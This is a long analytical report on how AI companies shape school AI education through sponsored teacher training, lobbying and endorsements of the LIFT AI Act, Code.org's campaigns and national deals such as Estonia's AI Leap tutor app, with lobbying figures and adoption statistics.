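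Some training, such as the union's San Antonio workshop, isn't tied to one product. At workshops in New York that the union let Singer attend, teachers also used Suno, a song generator, to make songs that help pupils remember a subject. She told PBS she found the sessions really useful.

Besides selling to schools, companies want to hire people who can use and build technology, so they have a reason to care whether pupils learn something. For hiring, broad skills matter more than loyalty to a brand, so in this respect the companies' interests are closer to the pupils' than critics sometimes acknowledge.

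All of this is a good reason for schools to accept the companies' money, but a weaker reason to let the companies write the lessons, because a company that only wants to fill a gap could pay someone else to write them. Doctors face the same choice with drug companies. Most of those interviewed for *GPs' perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry* would have preferred training without drug company money because they thought it led to bias. They doubted that anyone else would pay, though some groups refused the money anyway.

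The gap can also give companies more influence. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) finds that states often use urgent language about an AI-driven future when they explain why schools must prepare pupils for work. It suggests that this may be due less to corporate influence than to governments' habit of relying on outsiders for expertise. Smith would presumably agree that governments lack expertise. But a state that can't judge an AI course will find it hard to tell when the course is marketing.

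Using several tools also does not remove every bias. Speakers at a seminar could compare five companies' statins fairly and never mention exercise. Similarly, trainers at a workshop can help a teacher choose among five chatbots while assuming that she should use one.

### Four questions about a course

A district can't read a company's mind, but it can read the course. Four questions would separate most education from most promotion.

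Whether a course is marketing depends partly on who wrote it. A course by teachers or academics is safer than one by the company's marketing staff, but formal independence isn't enough to prevent bias. Bowman (1986), in *The Impact of Drug Company Funding*, examined two courses on heart drugs at a university that had guidelines meant to prevent bias. The sponsor's drug still got 31% of all drug mentions in one course and 60% in the other, and both courses described it more favourably than its rivals. Joint authorship raises similar worries. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (2026), which brings together researchers who have worked with technology companies on AI literacy, raises the question of who holds the power in these partnerships.

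Bowman's method could also be used to check which tools a course shows, by counting the demonstrations in its slides that use each one. If 18 of 20 use the sponsor's chatbot, the course's providers should explain why. There can be a good reason, for example that the district has already bought the product and teachers need to learn it, but that reason doesn't apply to a course described as general AI literacy.

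A good course would cover mistakes, privacy and bias, and would also teach when not to use a chatbot and how to say no to one. PBS described a class that two teachers at a New Jersey charter school created for their 12th graders and pitched as a driver's licence for AI. Pupils listed the apps they used and worked out when they, rather than the technology, were in control. A company could teach this too. Microsoft has helped fund research in which pupils who had a chatbot summarise a text understood and remembered less than pupils who took notes, and a Microsoft course would be much more convincing if it included this finding.

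Finally, the course should disclose who paid for it, who paid the trainer, and whether the teachers' union or district gets money from the same company. Disclosure is the easiest test to pass and probably the least useful alone, since the doctors in DeJong's study almost certainly knew who was buying their lunch.

The Copilot workshop that Microsoft held in Manhattan the day before the academy's launch does badly on the first two tests, because the company was presenting its own products. Its result on limits is mixed if it was like the union workshops that Singer described to PBS, which covered privacy and security but not the hard questions she would want pupils to ask. Disclosure was good in that everybody could see Microsoft was there, but some teachers may not have known about Microsoft's grant, because the union hadn't yet announced it. The workshop was mostly product training, which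 could still have been worth a teacher's time but would be a poor substitute for a course in AI literacy.

Anthropic's published course, *AI Fluency for PK-12 Teachers*, does better. Its co-author, Teach For America, is an outside organisation but not an independent one. A district could check the company's claim that the course isn't specific to Claude by counting how many of its examples use Claude. Anthropic's involvement is also public. The third test matters most here, because a course can avoid favouring Claude and still favour using AI for nearly everything. Before adopting the course, a district should look for a lesson in which the right answer is not to use a chatbot, and write one if it can't find any.

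## Lobbying and advocacy for AI in the curriculum

A law can affect thousands of schools at once, while companies offering free accounts and training win schools over one teacher or district at a time. If a state requires an AI course for a high school diploma, every district needs lessons, teachers and probably software. Companies can press for such laws in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Lobbying, in the legal sense, means paying people to contact lawmakers or officials about their decisions. A company that lobbies the federal government must publicly report which lobbyists it used, what they discussed and how much it paid, according to *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier's newsletter article on AI lobbying. An endorsement is a public statement of support, often a line in a lawmaker's press release, and doesn't require such a report. A company can also give money to a nonprofit that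 campaigns to change the law. It would normally treat the gift as charity, so the money wouldn't appear in its lobbying total.

The same person may work on both lobbying and public advocacy. Anne Wall, Google's head of federal affairs, signed Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025. Three months later she gave the company's statement supporting the LIFT AI Act, the bill on AI teaching that the companies have backed most openly.

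### The LIFT AI Act

The Literacy in Future Technologies Artificial Intelligence Act would let the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, pay for the development of AI lessons and teacher training. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced it on 28 April 2026 (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, 2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, had introduced the matching House bill in September 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 5584*, 2025).

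The idea is older than the companies' current push into schools. The local news site What's Up Newp reported that Kean and Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, led an earlier version of the bill through the House Science Committee. Congress Docket's *LIFT AI Act* (2024) shows that the committee approved it by voice vote in September 2024 and that no further action followed. The vote took place ten months before the AFT announced its academy.

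The U.S. Senate's *Literacy in Future Technologies Artificial Intelligence Act* defines AI literacy as the age-appropriate knowledge and ability to use AI effectively, interpret its outputs critically, solve problems "in an AI-enabled world" and reduce potential risks. The definition doesn't mention knowing how AI works or Singer's questions about who builds these systems and who profits from them. A teacher could treat a lesson on when not to use a chatbot as a way of reducing risks, but the bill doesn't call for one.

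Only colleges and nonprofits could apply for the grants, alone or together, and NSF would choose among them on merit. They could use the money to write lessons, run courses and mentoring for teachers, make hands-on learning tools, add AI to existing subjects or develop tests of AI literacy. The NSF director could also approve other activities.

AI companies therefore couldn't apply for a grant themselves, but a nonprofit that they fund could. Code.org, which has received money from Microsoft and Google, would be an obvious candidate. The AFT's academy might be another, if NSF accepted it as a nonprofit. A grant would make either of them less dependent on the companies, so this isn't necessarily bad.

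The bill would not require any school to teach anything, and it names no sum of money. The director "may" make awards through new or existing programmes, so NSF could spend nothing, or could pay for AI literacy by spending less on something else. The opening section goes further and declares it national policy to promote "the appropriate integration of AI into education". Integration could mean using AI in every subject, which is a bigger change than teaching pupils about it, but this section is a statement of opinion and wouldn't bind anyone.

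#### Who supports it

Schiff's office listed seven endorsers: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the computer maker HP, the AFT and two trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association. Anthropic wasn't among them. In June, the Office of Congressman Gabe Amo's *"May the Force Be With You!" Amo Secures Committee Passage* (2026) named the same endorsers except Microsoft and HP, while the House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026) named only Google, the Information Technology Industry Council and an organisation called SeedAI.

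The companies' statements came from their government affairs staff. Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, said the bill would help pupils gain AI skills "essential to the economy of the future". Wall said the next generation needed the skills to use AI tools "responsibly and effectively".

Weingarten of the AFT said pupils should be "critical thinkers", not passive consumers. A month later she called for elementary schools to have no student-facing AI, yet the AFT was still on Amo's list of endorsers in late June. Endorsing the bill can be consistent with her call, since a teacher can explain to seven-year-olds that a chatbot makes mistakes without letting them use one. The two are harder to reconcile if the NSF pays for hands-on AI tools for the same children, which the bill would allow.

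Companies give up very little by endorsing the bill, because it does not require them to protect pupils' data, test their products or tell districts how those products work. Microsoft gave up more when it accepted the union's privacy standard, which limited what it could do with its customers' data.

#### The committee vote and the objections

In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 5584, the LIFT bill, by 34 votes to 1. *Full Committee Markup*, the committee's record of the session, shows that it approved ten AI bills, eight of them unanimously, and that LIFT was one of the other two. The companies' support may have helped, but given how widely the committee supported AI bills, it would probably have approved this one anyway.

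Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, offered the only amendment to the LIFT bill and then withdrew it, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. A related bill, the NSF AI Education Act, mainly expands scholarships, fellowships and training in AI, but the committee added workshops to find gaps in the data and in published findings on how AI in the classroom affects children. LIFT funds ways to measure pupils' AI skills but doesn't mention measuring whether AI benefits them.

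404 Media's *OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft Back Bill to Fund 'AI Literacy' in Schools* objects that LIFT defines AI literacy as using AI, that it gives the job to an agency whose research funding the Trump administration has cut heavily, and that teachers and young people already hate AI literacy. The first objection is partly right, because the definition puts use first and omits how AI works, but it also includes critical judgement and risk. The last is too sweeping, because some teachers do hate AI literacy, but others, such as those at the San Antonio workshop, planned to use AI the following week.

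The objection about NSF's budget is the strongest. If Congress adds no money, a grant for AI lessons could displace a grant for research on how children learn fractions, for example. 404 Media is wrong that the bill would "change the K-12 curriculum", because it would pay people to develop lessons that schools would not have to use.

The committee's page lists no step after the June vote, and the bill had not become law by December 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as they did after 2024.

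Congress had passed no rules for AI in schools by 30 July 2026, when Turner's *Congress hasn't passed AI rules for schools* (2026) described 98 teenagers meeting in Boston to draft their own. Vilcarino's *At U.S. Senate Hearing, a Call for AI That Protects 'Human Judgment'* (2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in June 2026 said state and district leaders should press for guardrails, and that teachers needed training because the technology was changing so fast. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Unveils Bipartisan Back-to-School Agenda for AI in K-12 Education* (2026) proposes AI labs in schools and more teacher training, but also limits on screen time.

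### The executive order and the White House pledge

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth. Executive orders direct federal agencies and can't by themselves set what schools teach. This one created a White House task force on AI education and a national AI competition for students. In it, Trump also asked agencies to form partnerships with companies and nonprofits to produce AI lessons, and told the education secretary to give AI priority in teacher-training grants.

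The grants probably matter most to districts. The Education Department finalised a rule giving AI priority on 13 April 2026, according to Working Educators' *AI Education Policy 2026* (2026), a policy tracker for teachers. A priority can give an application that includes AI a better chance of winning, though it doesn't add money. Districts that want the grant for other reasons then have an incentive to add some AI, which they can do at little cost by using free training from OpenAI or Microsoft.

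In January 2026, Education Week described the federal government's work on AI in schools as "mostly focused on expanding its use", with less attention to rules for using it appropriately.

Companies publicly take part in this effort mainly through a pledge that the White House published on 30 June 2025. More than 60 companies and other organisations signed at the start, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signers promise to make resources available to young people and teachers over four years, and can choose to offer money, lessons, software, teacher training or advice from their staff.

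The pledge sets no minimum amount of help and doesn't require the help to be new, so a company could keep it by giving schools free accounts it had already planned to give. The pledge also includes no audit and no penalty for signers that do nothing, so in practice only journalists and campaigners are likely to check. They would struggle to show that a company had broken it, because almost any free product for schools would count.

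Signing still offers a company good publicity and a connection to the officials in charge of the policy. Sundar Pichai described Google's $150 million in grants at an event of the same task force in September 2025.

Companies also lobby officials about how to carry out an order after the president has signed it. Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, listed the AI education order in its lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025 (*LD-2 Disclosure Form*, 2026). The list includes several other orders, including one on cybersecurity, and doesn't show what Oracle wanted from any of them.

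### What lobbying reports reveal about schools

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October count by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

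These figures are a poor guide to lobbying on schools. They leave out Google and Microsoft, which have the most school customers, and include Nvidia, which doesn't make a school chatbot. They also cover every subject the companies lobbied on. In the spring, Anthropic's lobbyists concentrated on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

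The other big companies' totals have the same problem. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* reports the spending of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had 111 lobbyists. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's spending. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter summarises what several companies reported discussing early in the year.

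| Company | Period in 2026 | Spending on all topics | School topics reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | April–June | $5.3 million | AI tools for education; three bills on AI teaching |
| Microsoft | January–March | Not in Axios' summary | AI in education |
| OpenAI | January–March | Its highest quarter up to then | None in Axios' summary |
| Anthropic | April–June | Nearly $2 million | None in Axios' summary |
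| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | July–September | About $7.5 million | POGO gives no split by topic |
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million | Gold gives no split by topic |

OpenAI's row lists its first-quarter lobbying topics as copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. The company endorsed a bill on AI lessons soon afterwards, so it helps to look at endorsements as well.

The clearest link between lobbying and AI teaching is in Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June. Under education, it lists "AI tools for education", school internet access and job skills. Under labour, it lists about two dozen bills, including the LIFT AI Act, the NSF AI Education Act and the AI Literacy and Inclusion Act. Google's report for the last quarter of 2025 had an identical education entry but named none of those three bills. One of them, H.R. 5584, had existed since September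 2025, so Google seems to have started lobbying on it, or at least reporting that it did, only in 2026.

Google's filing gives LIFT's number as H.R. 5583 instead of H.R. 5584, and Oracle's swaps two digits in the executive order's number, so a search for the correct numbers would miss both filings.

Google also reports lobbying on dozens of bills about children online, such as the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act and the Kids Online Safety Act. Some of them could change what a company may do with data from pupils' accounts, but they aren't specifically about school records. The filing doesn't show whether Google supported or opposed the bills it lists. Google's endorsement of LIFT shows that it supported that bill, but for most of the others the filing is evidence only that Google lobbied on them.

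Readers can't work out from Google's lobbying disclosure how much it spent on each topic. The form requires one total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and a list of topics without amounts. The number of lobbyists listed under each topic isn't a useful guide to spending either, because the same few people cover nearly all of them. Ed An, for example, is listed under education, immigration, tax and energy.

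The companies surely spent something on lobbying about schools, but the law doesn't make them reveal how much, so no one can confidently assign any of Alphabet's $5.3 million or POGO's $37 million to schools. Dividing Alphabet's total equally among the 16 or more subject areas in Google's report would give education about $330,000 at most, but nothing suggests that the lobbyists divided their time equally. A single meeting about chip exports could have taken more preparation than a whole quarter's work on schools.

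The totals may also be too low. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that Google moved its lobbying into a subsidiary, which kept lobbying by its executives out of the filings. William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited a manual on lobbying law, called this "a shell game". Google replied that the change was technical and in line with other companies' practice, and that it complied fully with the law. If Luneburg is right, the time a chief executive spent discussing AI lessons with a senator would not count towards the total.

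Industry-wide lobbying figures are larger but even harder to connect with classrooms. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people, but that covers anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once in 2025, including lobbyists for hospitals, banks and arms makers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

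Spending on elections is even larger. AI developers, their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The donors wanted to elect candidates who shared their views on AI policy. This money can hardly be counted as spending on education, although those candidates may well vote on school bills one day.

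Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO's own article notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Nobody can separate the money spent on lobbying about schools from other lobbying spending, so it can't show which side has more money on that issue.

### From Code.org to CodeAI

The third method, funding a nonprofit that campaigns, has already changed what American schools teach. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told an audience in Scotland that British schools were failing to teach computer science. A year later Microsoft made a similar complaint about American schools and pointed to a shortage of engineers.

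The message caught on in 2013, when Code.org posted a video featuring Bill Gates of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, in which Zuckerberg said there weren't enough trained people. With funding from Microsoft and Google, Code.org then helped persuade dozens of states to pass laws promoting computer science, The Next Web reported. Such laws might pay for teacher training, require high schools to offer a course or, at their strongest, require every pupil to take one.

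Demand for new programmers has since fallen, because AI can write much of the routine code that employers used to give beginners. *Momentum Builds to Expand Coding Education to Learning About AI* (Langreo, 2026) reported that many students who want careers in computer science are worried. Code.org's yearly introductory event for pupils, the Hour of Code, became the Hour of AI in December 2025. Code.org renamed itself CodeAI in June 2026.

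A child who started kindergarten in autumn 2013, a few months after the video, would have finished high school in the month that Code.org changed its name. The companies did need programmers in 2013, and many people who learned to code in the following years found well-paid jobs. But a forecast of what employers will want has to hold for 13 years to be right for a child just starting school, and the companies' forecast didn't. Forecasts about AI skills could become outdated sooner, since the technology is changing faster.

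Karim Meghji, CodeAI's chief executive, told Langreo that the organisation's mission hadn't changed. It will still teach coding, because pupils need to understand code to judge what an AI has written. It will also teach more about data and how AI models work, including the probabilities behind a chatbot's answers and perhaps the chips chatbots run on. He compared schools today to a classroom where pupils have been given car keys but haven't been taught to drive.

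This is a good answer to the criticism that AI literacy means learning to use a company's chatbot. A pupil who has trained a small model and seen bad data ruin it has learned something that applies to Gemini, Claude and whatever replaces them. The course Meghji describes is also broader than the definition in the LIFT AI Act. However, the comparison with driving assumes that everybody should use AI, which is one of the things parents and teachers are arguing about.

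#### The campaign for a required course

Code.org began campaigning for AI to be a required subject before it changed its name. In May 2025 it organised an open letter calling for computer science and AI to be a core part of schooling. More than 250 chief executives signed it, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella. The accompanying campaign asks states to require a course in these subjects for high school graduation.

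The letter argued that a single high school computer science course raises later wages by 8%. Even if that is right, the figure is based on people who took computer science before chatbots could write code. It doesn't show how a course on AI would affect the wages of someone who leaves school in 2030.

A required course has much larger effects than an optional one. If a state with 100,000 pupils in each high school year required a half-year course in classes of 25, it would need 4,000 classes a year. A full-time teacher who teaches five classes in each half of the year can cover 10, so the state would need 400 teachers. If only one pupil in ten chose the course, it would need 40.

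Few states have hundreds of spare teachers who know how AI works, so most would have to train teachers of other subjects and would find it hard to refuse free training from AI companies. Pupils would also have to give up half a year of something else.

Bryan Twarek, a vice president of the Computer Science Teachers Association, is uneasy about the companies' role even though his members would benefit from a requirement. "In other disciplines, we don't have industry driving K-12 curricular or policy decisions," he told Singer, adding that "we probably shouldn't". Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among his association's biggest donors. Their funding evidently hasn't stopped him from criticising them, but it is hard to find an organisation in this field that doesn't take their money.

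### State bills on AI in the classroom

States decide what pupils must study, so their laws matter more than LIFT for most schools. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker 2026 State AI in Education Bills* (2026) follows 71 bills in 27 states on AI in classroom teaching. By June, when the tracker listed 68 bills, ten had become law, according to Working Educators. ExcelinEd's *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026) cites a higher count of nearly 100 bills that could directly affect pupils' use of AI.

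MultiState's *State AI Education Policy Balances Innovation with Student Protections* sorts state proposals on AI in education into general frameworks for using AI in schools, limits on pupils' use and additions to the curriculum. A bill can do more than one of these. Taylor and Denning (2026) reported in June, in *Putting guardrails on AI in education. Bipartisan support for NC legislation*, that a North Carolina bill backed by both parties would require schools to teach about AI and would also set ethical boundaries for it.

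Lawmakers are often responding to confusion. In States Newsroom's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026), a state senator said school AI policies in Maryland were "all over the map". Some states have gone further and limited screens in general. A new Iowa law caps digital instruction at 60 minutes a day from kindergarten through fifth grade. The cap isn't specific to AI, but it would leave little time for a chatbot.

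Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly endorsed LIFT, but they have not taken a comparable public position for or against state bills that would keep AI away from pupils, so it is much harder to tell where they stand on those bills. The clearest evidence of resistance concerns AI laws in general. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, reported that federal AI lobbyists work overwhelmingly for corporate interests, some of which want to block state rules on the industry. Whether a federal block would cover a state's rules for its own schools would depend on the wording, since states can usually decide what their schools buy and teach.

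The companies' interests also differ. A ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools would affect Anthropic and Microsoft very little, because neither lets children that young use its chatbot at school. Google would lose the most, because it offers Gemini to pupils of every age. OpenAI might welcome a competitor's loss of that advantage. All four could benefit from a law requiring AI lessons in high school.

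State lobbying records may not show which companies lobbied on AI in schools. The State of Wisconsin's *Google LLC and its Affiliates*, the company's registration as an employer of lobbyists, lists its interests only as "Matters affecting Internet products and services". That could cover a bill on chatbots in schools or one on online shopping. Companies can also leave the lobbying to a trade group, in which case a lawmaker may hear their objections without learning which companies objected.

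A state law requiring transparency from school technology vendors would test the companies' support for AI literacy better than LIFT does. An interviewee told Education Week that such rules were missing from the discussion, and that it was hard for each school and district to ask for the information separately. The state officials who run school technology were still asking how to vet AI tools. A state could require any company that sells or gives a chatbot to schools to publish what data it collects, how it tested the product with children and what it will charge when the free period ends. Unlike LIFT, this would place a burden on the companies, so an endorsement from Google or OpenAI would be stronger evidence of their support.

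## Agreements with governments outside the United States

In a country with a national school system, a company can get its chatbot into every school through one agreement with a ministry, instead of having to persuade 50 states and thousands of districts as it would in the United States. Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic have all made such agreements since June 2025. The agreements differ in who pays and, more importantly, in who decides how teachers and pupils use the chatbot.

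| Country | Company | What it supplies | Who pays | Who gets training | Who sets the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Microsoft | AI tools and training | Not given | Students and educators, more than 200,000 in all | Not given |
| Thailand | Microsoft | Online lessons and teacher training | Free to students; otherwise not given | 150,000 teachers | Not given |
| Kazakhstan | OpenAI | 165,000 ChatGPT Edu licences | Private investors | 84,000 educators by May 2026 | Main contract is between OpenAI and two other companies |
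| India | OpenAI | ChatGPT for teachers in government schools | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| El Salvador | xAI | A tutoring system for more than 1 million pupils | Not given | Not given | xAI and the government develop the system together |
| Estonia | OpenAI and Google | ChatGPT and Gemini for teachers, an adapted ChatGPT for pupils | Half the state, half private partners | About 4,900 teachers | The ministry, a foundation and the University of Tartu |
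| Iceland | Google and Anthropic | Gemini or Claude for teachers | Not given | About 560 teachers | National education authorities |

### What the companies have delivered

Microsoft began offering free online lessons in AI skills to hundreds of thousands of students in Thailand in June 2025 and added teacher training several months later, Singer reported. The Emirates got both tools and training from Microsoft, but they also joined OpenAI's programme for governments in January 2026, so they aren't committed to one supplier. The figures for both countries are what Microsoft said it would supply, and they don't show how many people finished a course or use Copilot. OpenAI's commitment to India is also only a promise.

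Much more is known about Kazakhstan, where the funding is, unusually, private. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education* lists two ministries among the signatories of the memorandum, signed in Washington in November 2025, along with OpenAI, the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom and the financial company Freedom Holding. But the main contract is between OpenAI, Freedom Holding and the education technology business Bilim Group, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins First Global Cohort of OpenAI Edu Initiative*. Private investment covers the whole cost, according to DKNews' *ChatGPT Edu to be introduced in Kazakhstan’s schools and universities*, and schools get the licences free.

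Freedom Holding's funding saves the state money, but it probably weakens the ministries' bargaining position. If the company stopped paying, the ministries would have to find the money themselves or take away a tool that teachers are used to.

OpenAI (2026) reported in May that 84,000 Kazakh educators had completed its AI-readiness training, about half the number of licences. In the first month, roughly a quarter of the licences were in use. The 44,000 active educators sent 1.5 million prompts, or 34 each, which is about one a day.

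El Salvador's agreement with xAI is the most ambitious. In December 2025, xAI (2025) promised to put its Grok chatbot into more than 5,000 public schools within two years, as a tutor that adjusts to each pupil's pace. This would require adding nearly seven schools a day, including weekends. Four months later, Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) still described the project as "expected to reach" a million children. Grok was also a contentious choice for children, and NDTV's report on the deal noted allegations that the chatbot had denied the Holocaust.

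OpenAI has a standing programme for governments, Education for Countries, which started with eight members in January 2026 and added Singapore in May. Some of its results are hard to interpret. For example, the company says more than a million students in Jordan have "engaged" an AI assistant, Siraj, but that could mean daily use or a single question.

Greece joined the programme but wrote its own rules. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of a report OpenAI published in November, describes a Greek ministerial decision of May 2026 on AI in secondary schools. Under the decision, schools take part voluntarily, and trained teachers supervise. Schools can't let AI decide a grade on its own or use it to build profiles of pupils or teachers, and each participating school must name a coordinator.

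### UNICEF's warning and the governments' reasons

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, has urged caution and called for more guidance for schools. Steven Vosloo, a digital policy specialist at the agency, compared the rush for AI with One Laptop per Child, an earlier global computer programme that he said wasted money and led to poor learning outcomes. "Unguided use of A.I. systems may actively de-skill students and teachers," he wrote in a post that Singer quoted.

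Vosloo's warning was about "unguided" use of chatbots, not all use in schools, and Estonia's government largely shares his worry. Its education minister, Kristina Kallas, defended going ahead by saying that "not doing anything, that's the worst option", according to Park. *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, from the Ministry of Education and Research, quotes the argument that schools can't ignore or ban new technology and so must lead its introduction.

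A survey by the think tank ThinkYoung, which Park also summarises, offers some support for this. It covered 5,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries in spring 2026. Of these, 79% had used AI for homework, but only 47% had received any guidance on how to do so. Of pupils without a teacher's guidance, 36% had AI do the assignment for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance. Schools that give guidance may well differ in other ways, so guidance might not explain the whole gap. Even if it does, the survey supports teaching pupils how to use chatbots, which a school can do without providing one.

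Other governments give more hopeful reasons. Kazakhstan wants to reduce teachers' paperwork and make lessons more personal. President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador wants his country to be a pioneer in AI-driven education, Newsday reported. xAI added that children in rural areas would get the same tutoring as those in cities. That would benefit rural children if the tutor works, but it is also the promise that worried Vosloo, because providing the tutor equally would still be a waste if it doesn't help children learn.

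Sierra Leone's education ministry supported a smaller project, a trial of Gemini with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools, described by Google DeepMind (2026). The minister, Conrad Sackey, said the country had to study its innovations rigorously. A ministry risks much less money with a trial of this size than by starting with a million children.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonian pupils were using chatbots well before their schools had a plan for them. *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* (2025), a paper from Tallinn University, reports on a survey of 15,631 pupils in grades 6 to 12 in spring 2024. Most had already used at least one AI tool, mainly for homework and essays. Teachers were behind them; in another study the paper cites, 53% had used such tools.

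Singer wrote that the national programme, AI Leap, began partly because a poll showed that more than 90% of high school pupils used AI. But Laura Kalda of AI Leap told an Irish parliamentary committee that the 2024 survey showed "up to" 90%, according to The Irish Times' *Educators should adopt trust-based approach to AI in schools, committee hears* (2026). Apolitical's *AI Leap* gives a range of 64% to 90%, so 90% is probably the figure for the group that used AI most. Officials worried that pupils with strong study habits would use AI to get further ahead, while others would rely on it instead of thinking for themselves.

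The programme's name recalls Tiger Leap, which put computers and internet access into Estonian schools in the 1990s. The idea for the new programme came from the president's digital advisory board, the education ministry and technology entrepreneurs, including founders of Skype and Wise, according to *Estonia* (2025), a notice from Eurydice, the European Commission's education information service. The nonprofit AI Leap Foundation helps manage the programme. Its chief executive, Ivo Visak, is a former teacher and school principal.

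#### Teachers first, then pupils

From the start, AI Leap covered all 154 upper secondary schools in the country, with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and about 4,900 teachers. The teachers got premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025. Each school has two trained lead teachers who run a group where colleagues compare what works in their subjects. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak said that what teachers learn in top-down training disappears once they are back in the classroom. The school groups are much closer to sustained help than the American union's short workshops are.

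Pupils were supposed to start in September 2025, but Estonian law gave schools no clear basis for using AI applications in lessons, and the rules on minors' data were also an obstacle. Digital Watch's *Legal barriers and low interest delay Estonia’s AI rollout in schools* added that pupils weren't very interested in a tool that wouldn't simply give them answers. Parliament changed the law in December, and pupils got the app, Iti, in late January 2026.

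#### A chatbot that answers with questions

Iti runs on ChatGPT Edu, but researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make it behave differently from ordinary ChatGPT. If a pupil asks ChatGPT for an essay about Greek gods, it writes one. Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time, and the pupil has to explain the task before getting help.

Part of the change is in the system instructions, which a model receives before the pupil types anything. The foundation's own developers keep revising these instructions. They test revisions against 19 criteria that Estonian educational psychologists based on what a good tutor does, and adjust the app where it fails. Under these criteria, the app should, for example, help pupils plan, prompt them to find their own mistakes, ask them to explain their reasoning and suggest a way to practise the same idea in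 a new setting.

The app keeps its answers short and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. Visak also wanted local safety advice, because pupils tend to use chatbots as diaries, mixing schoolwork with personal matters, and American emergency numbers don't help pupils in Estonia. The app can recognise warning signs and direct a pupil to Estonian support services.

Estonia's privacy rules are stricter than those of any US district. The law now treats a pupil's conversation with AI as private correspondence, so a teacher can't read it without the pupil's consent, even if the pupil has written something alarming. In US districts that use Google's tools, administrators can retrieve even a "temporary" chat. Estonia's rule makes pupils freer to ask embarrassing questions, but it also means that a pupil may tell the app about a serious problem without any adult finding out.

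All of this depends on pupils choosing Iti over the ChatGPT they have at home. Visak told Eesti Elu, an Estonian newspaper in Canada, that trying to compete with such tools would be "a pointless effort". He may be right, but pupils with an essay due the next morning have an obvious reason to use ChatGPT instead.

#### What it costs

The pilot year had a budget of €4 million. The state paid half, and private partners, including the telecoms company Telia, paid the rest. Spread over everyone in the programme, this is:

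€4,000,000 ÷ 24,900 = about €161 per person

The state's half is about €80. The published split doesn't show how much of the money goes to OpenAI or Google. *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout* describes an earlier plan for €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026.

The foundation also commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to study what could go wrong. The centre worked on the study from January to June 2026, and AI Leap lists the 12 risks on its website. A supplier could raise its price until the app became a burden on the state budget. A foreign company could also pass on values that conflict with Estonia's, or its service could fail during the school year. Building an Estonian app would reduce these risks, but the experts thought the replacement might be worse and less secure, so Estonia also faces lock-in.

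#### First results

By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated their premium accounts, up from 59% in December, and weekly users had risen from 1,456 to 3,523. That is more weekly users than teachers with activated accounts, since 71% of 4,900 teachers is 3,479. Perhaps the weekly count includes some teachers twice because they use both ChatGPT and Gemini.

Pupils were slower to start using Iti. About 7,700 of the 20,000 had activated it by March, and just under half of those used it each week, which is around 3,800 pupils, or 19% of the total. In May, Kallas said about half of the 20,000 were using it, Fintech Baltic reported. OpenAI said the same month that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, a figure that must count all pupils with access, whether or not they use it.

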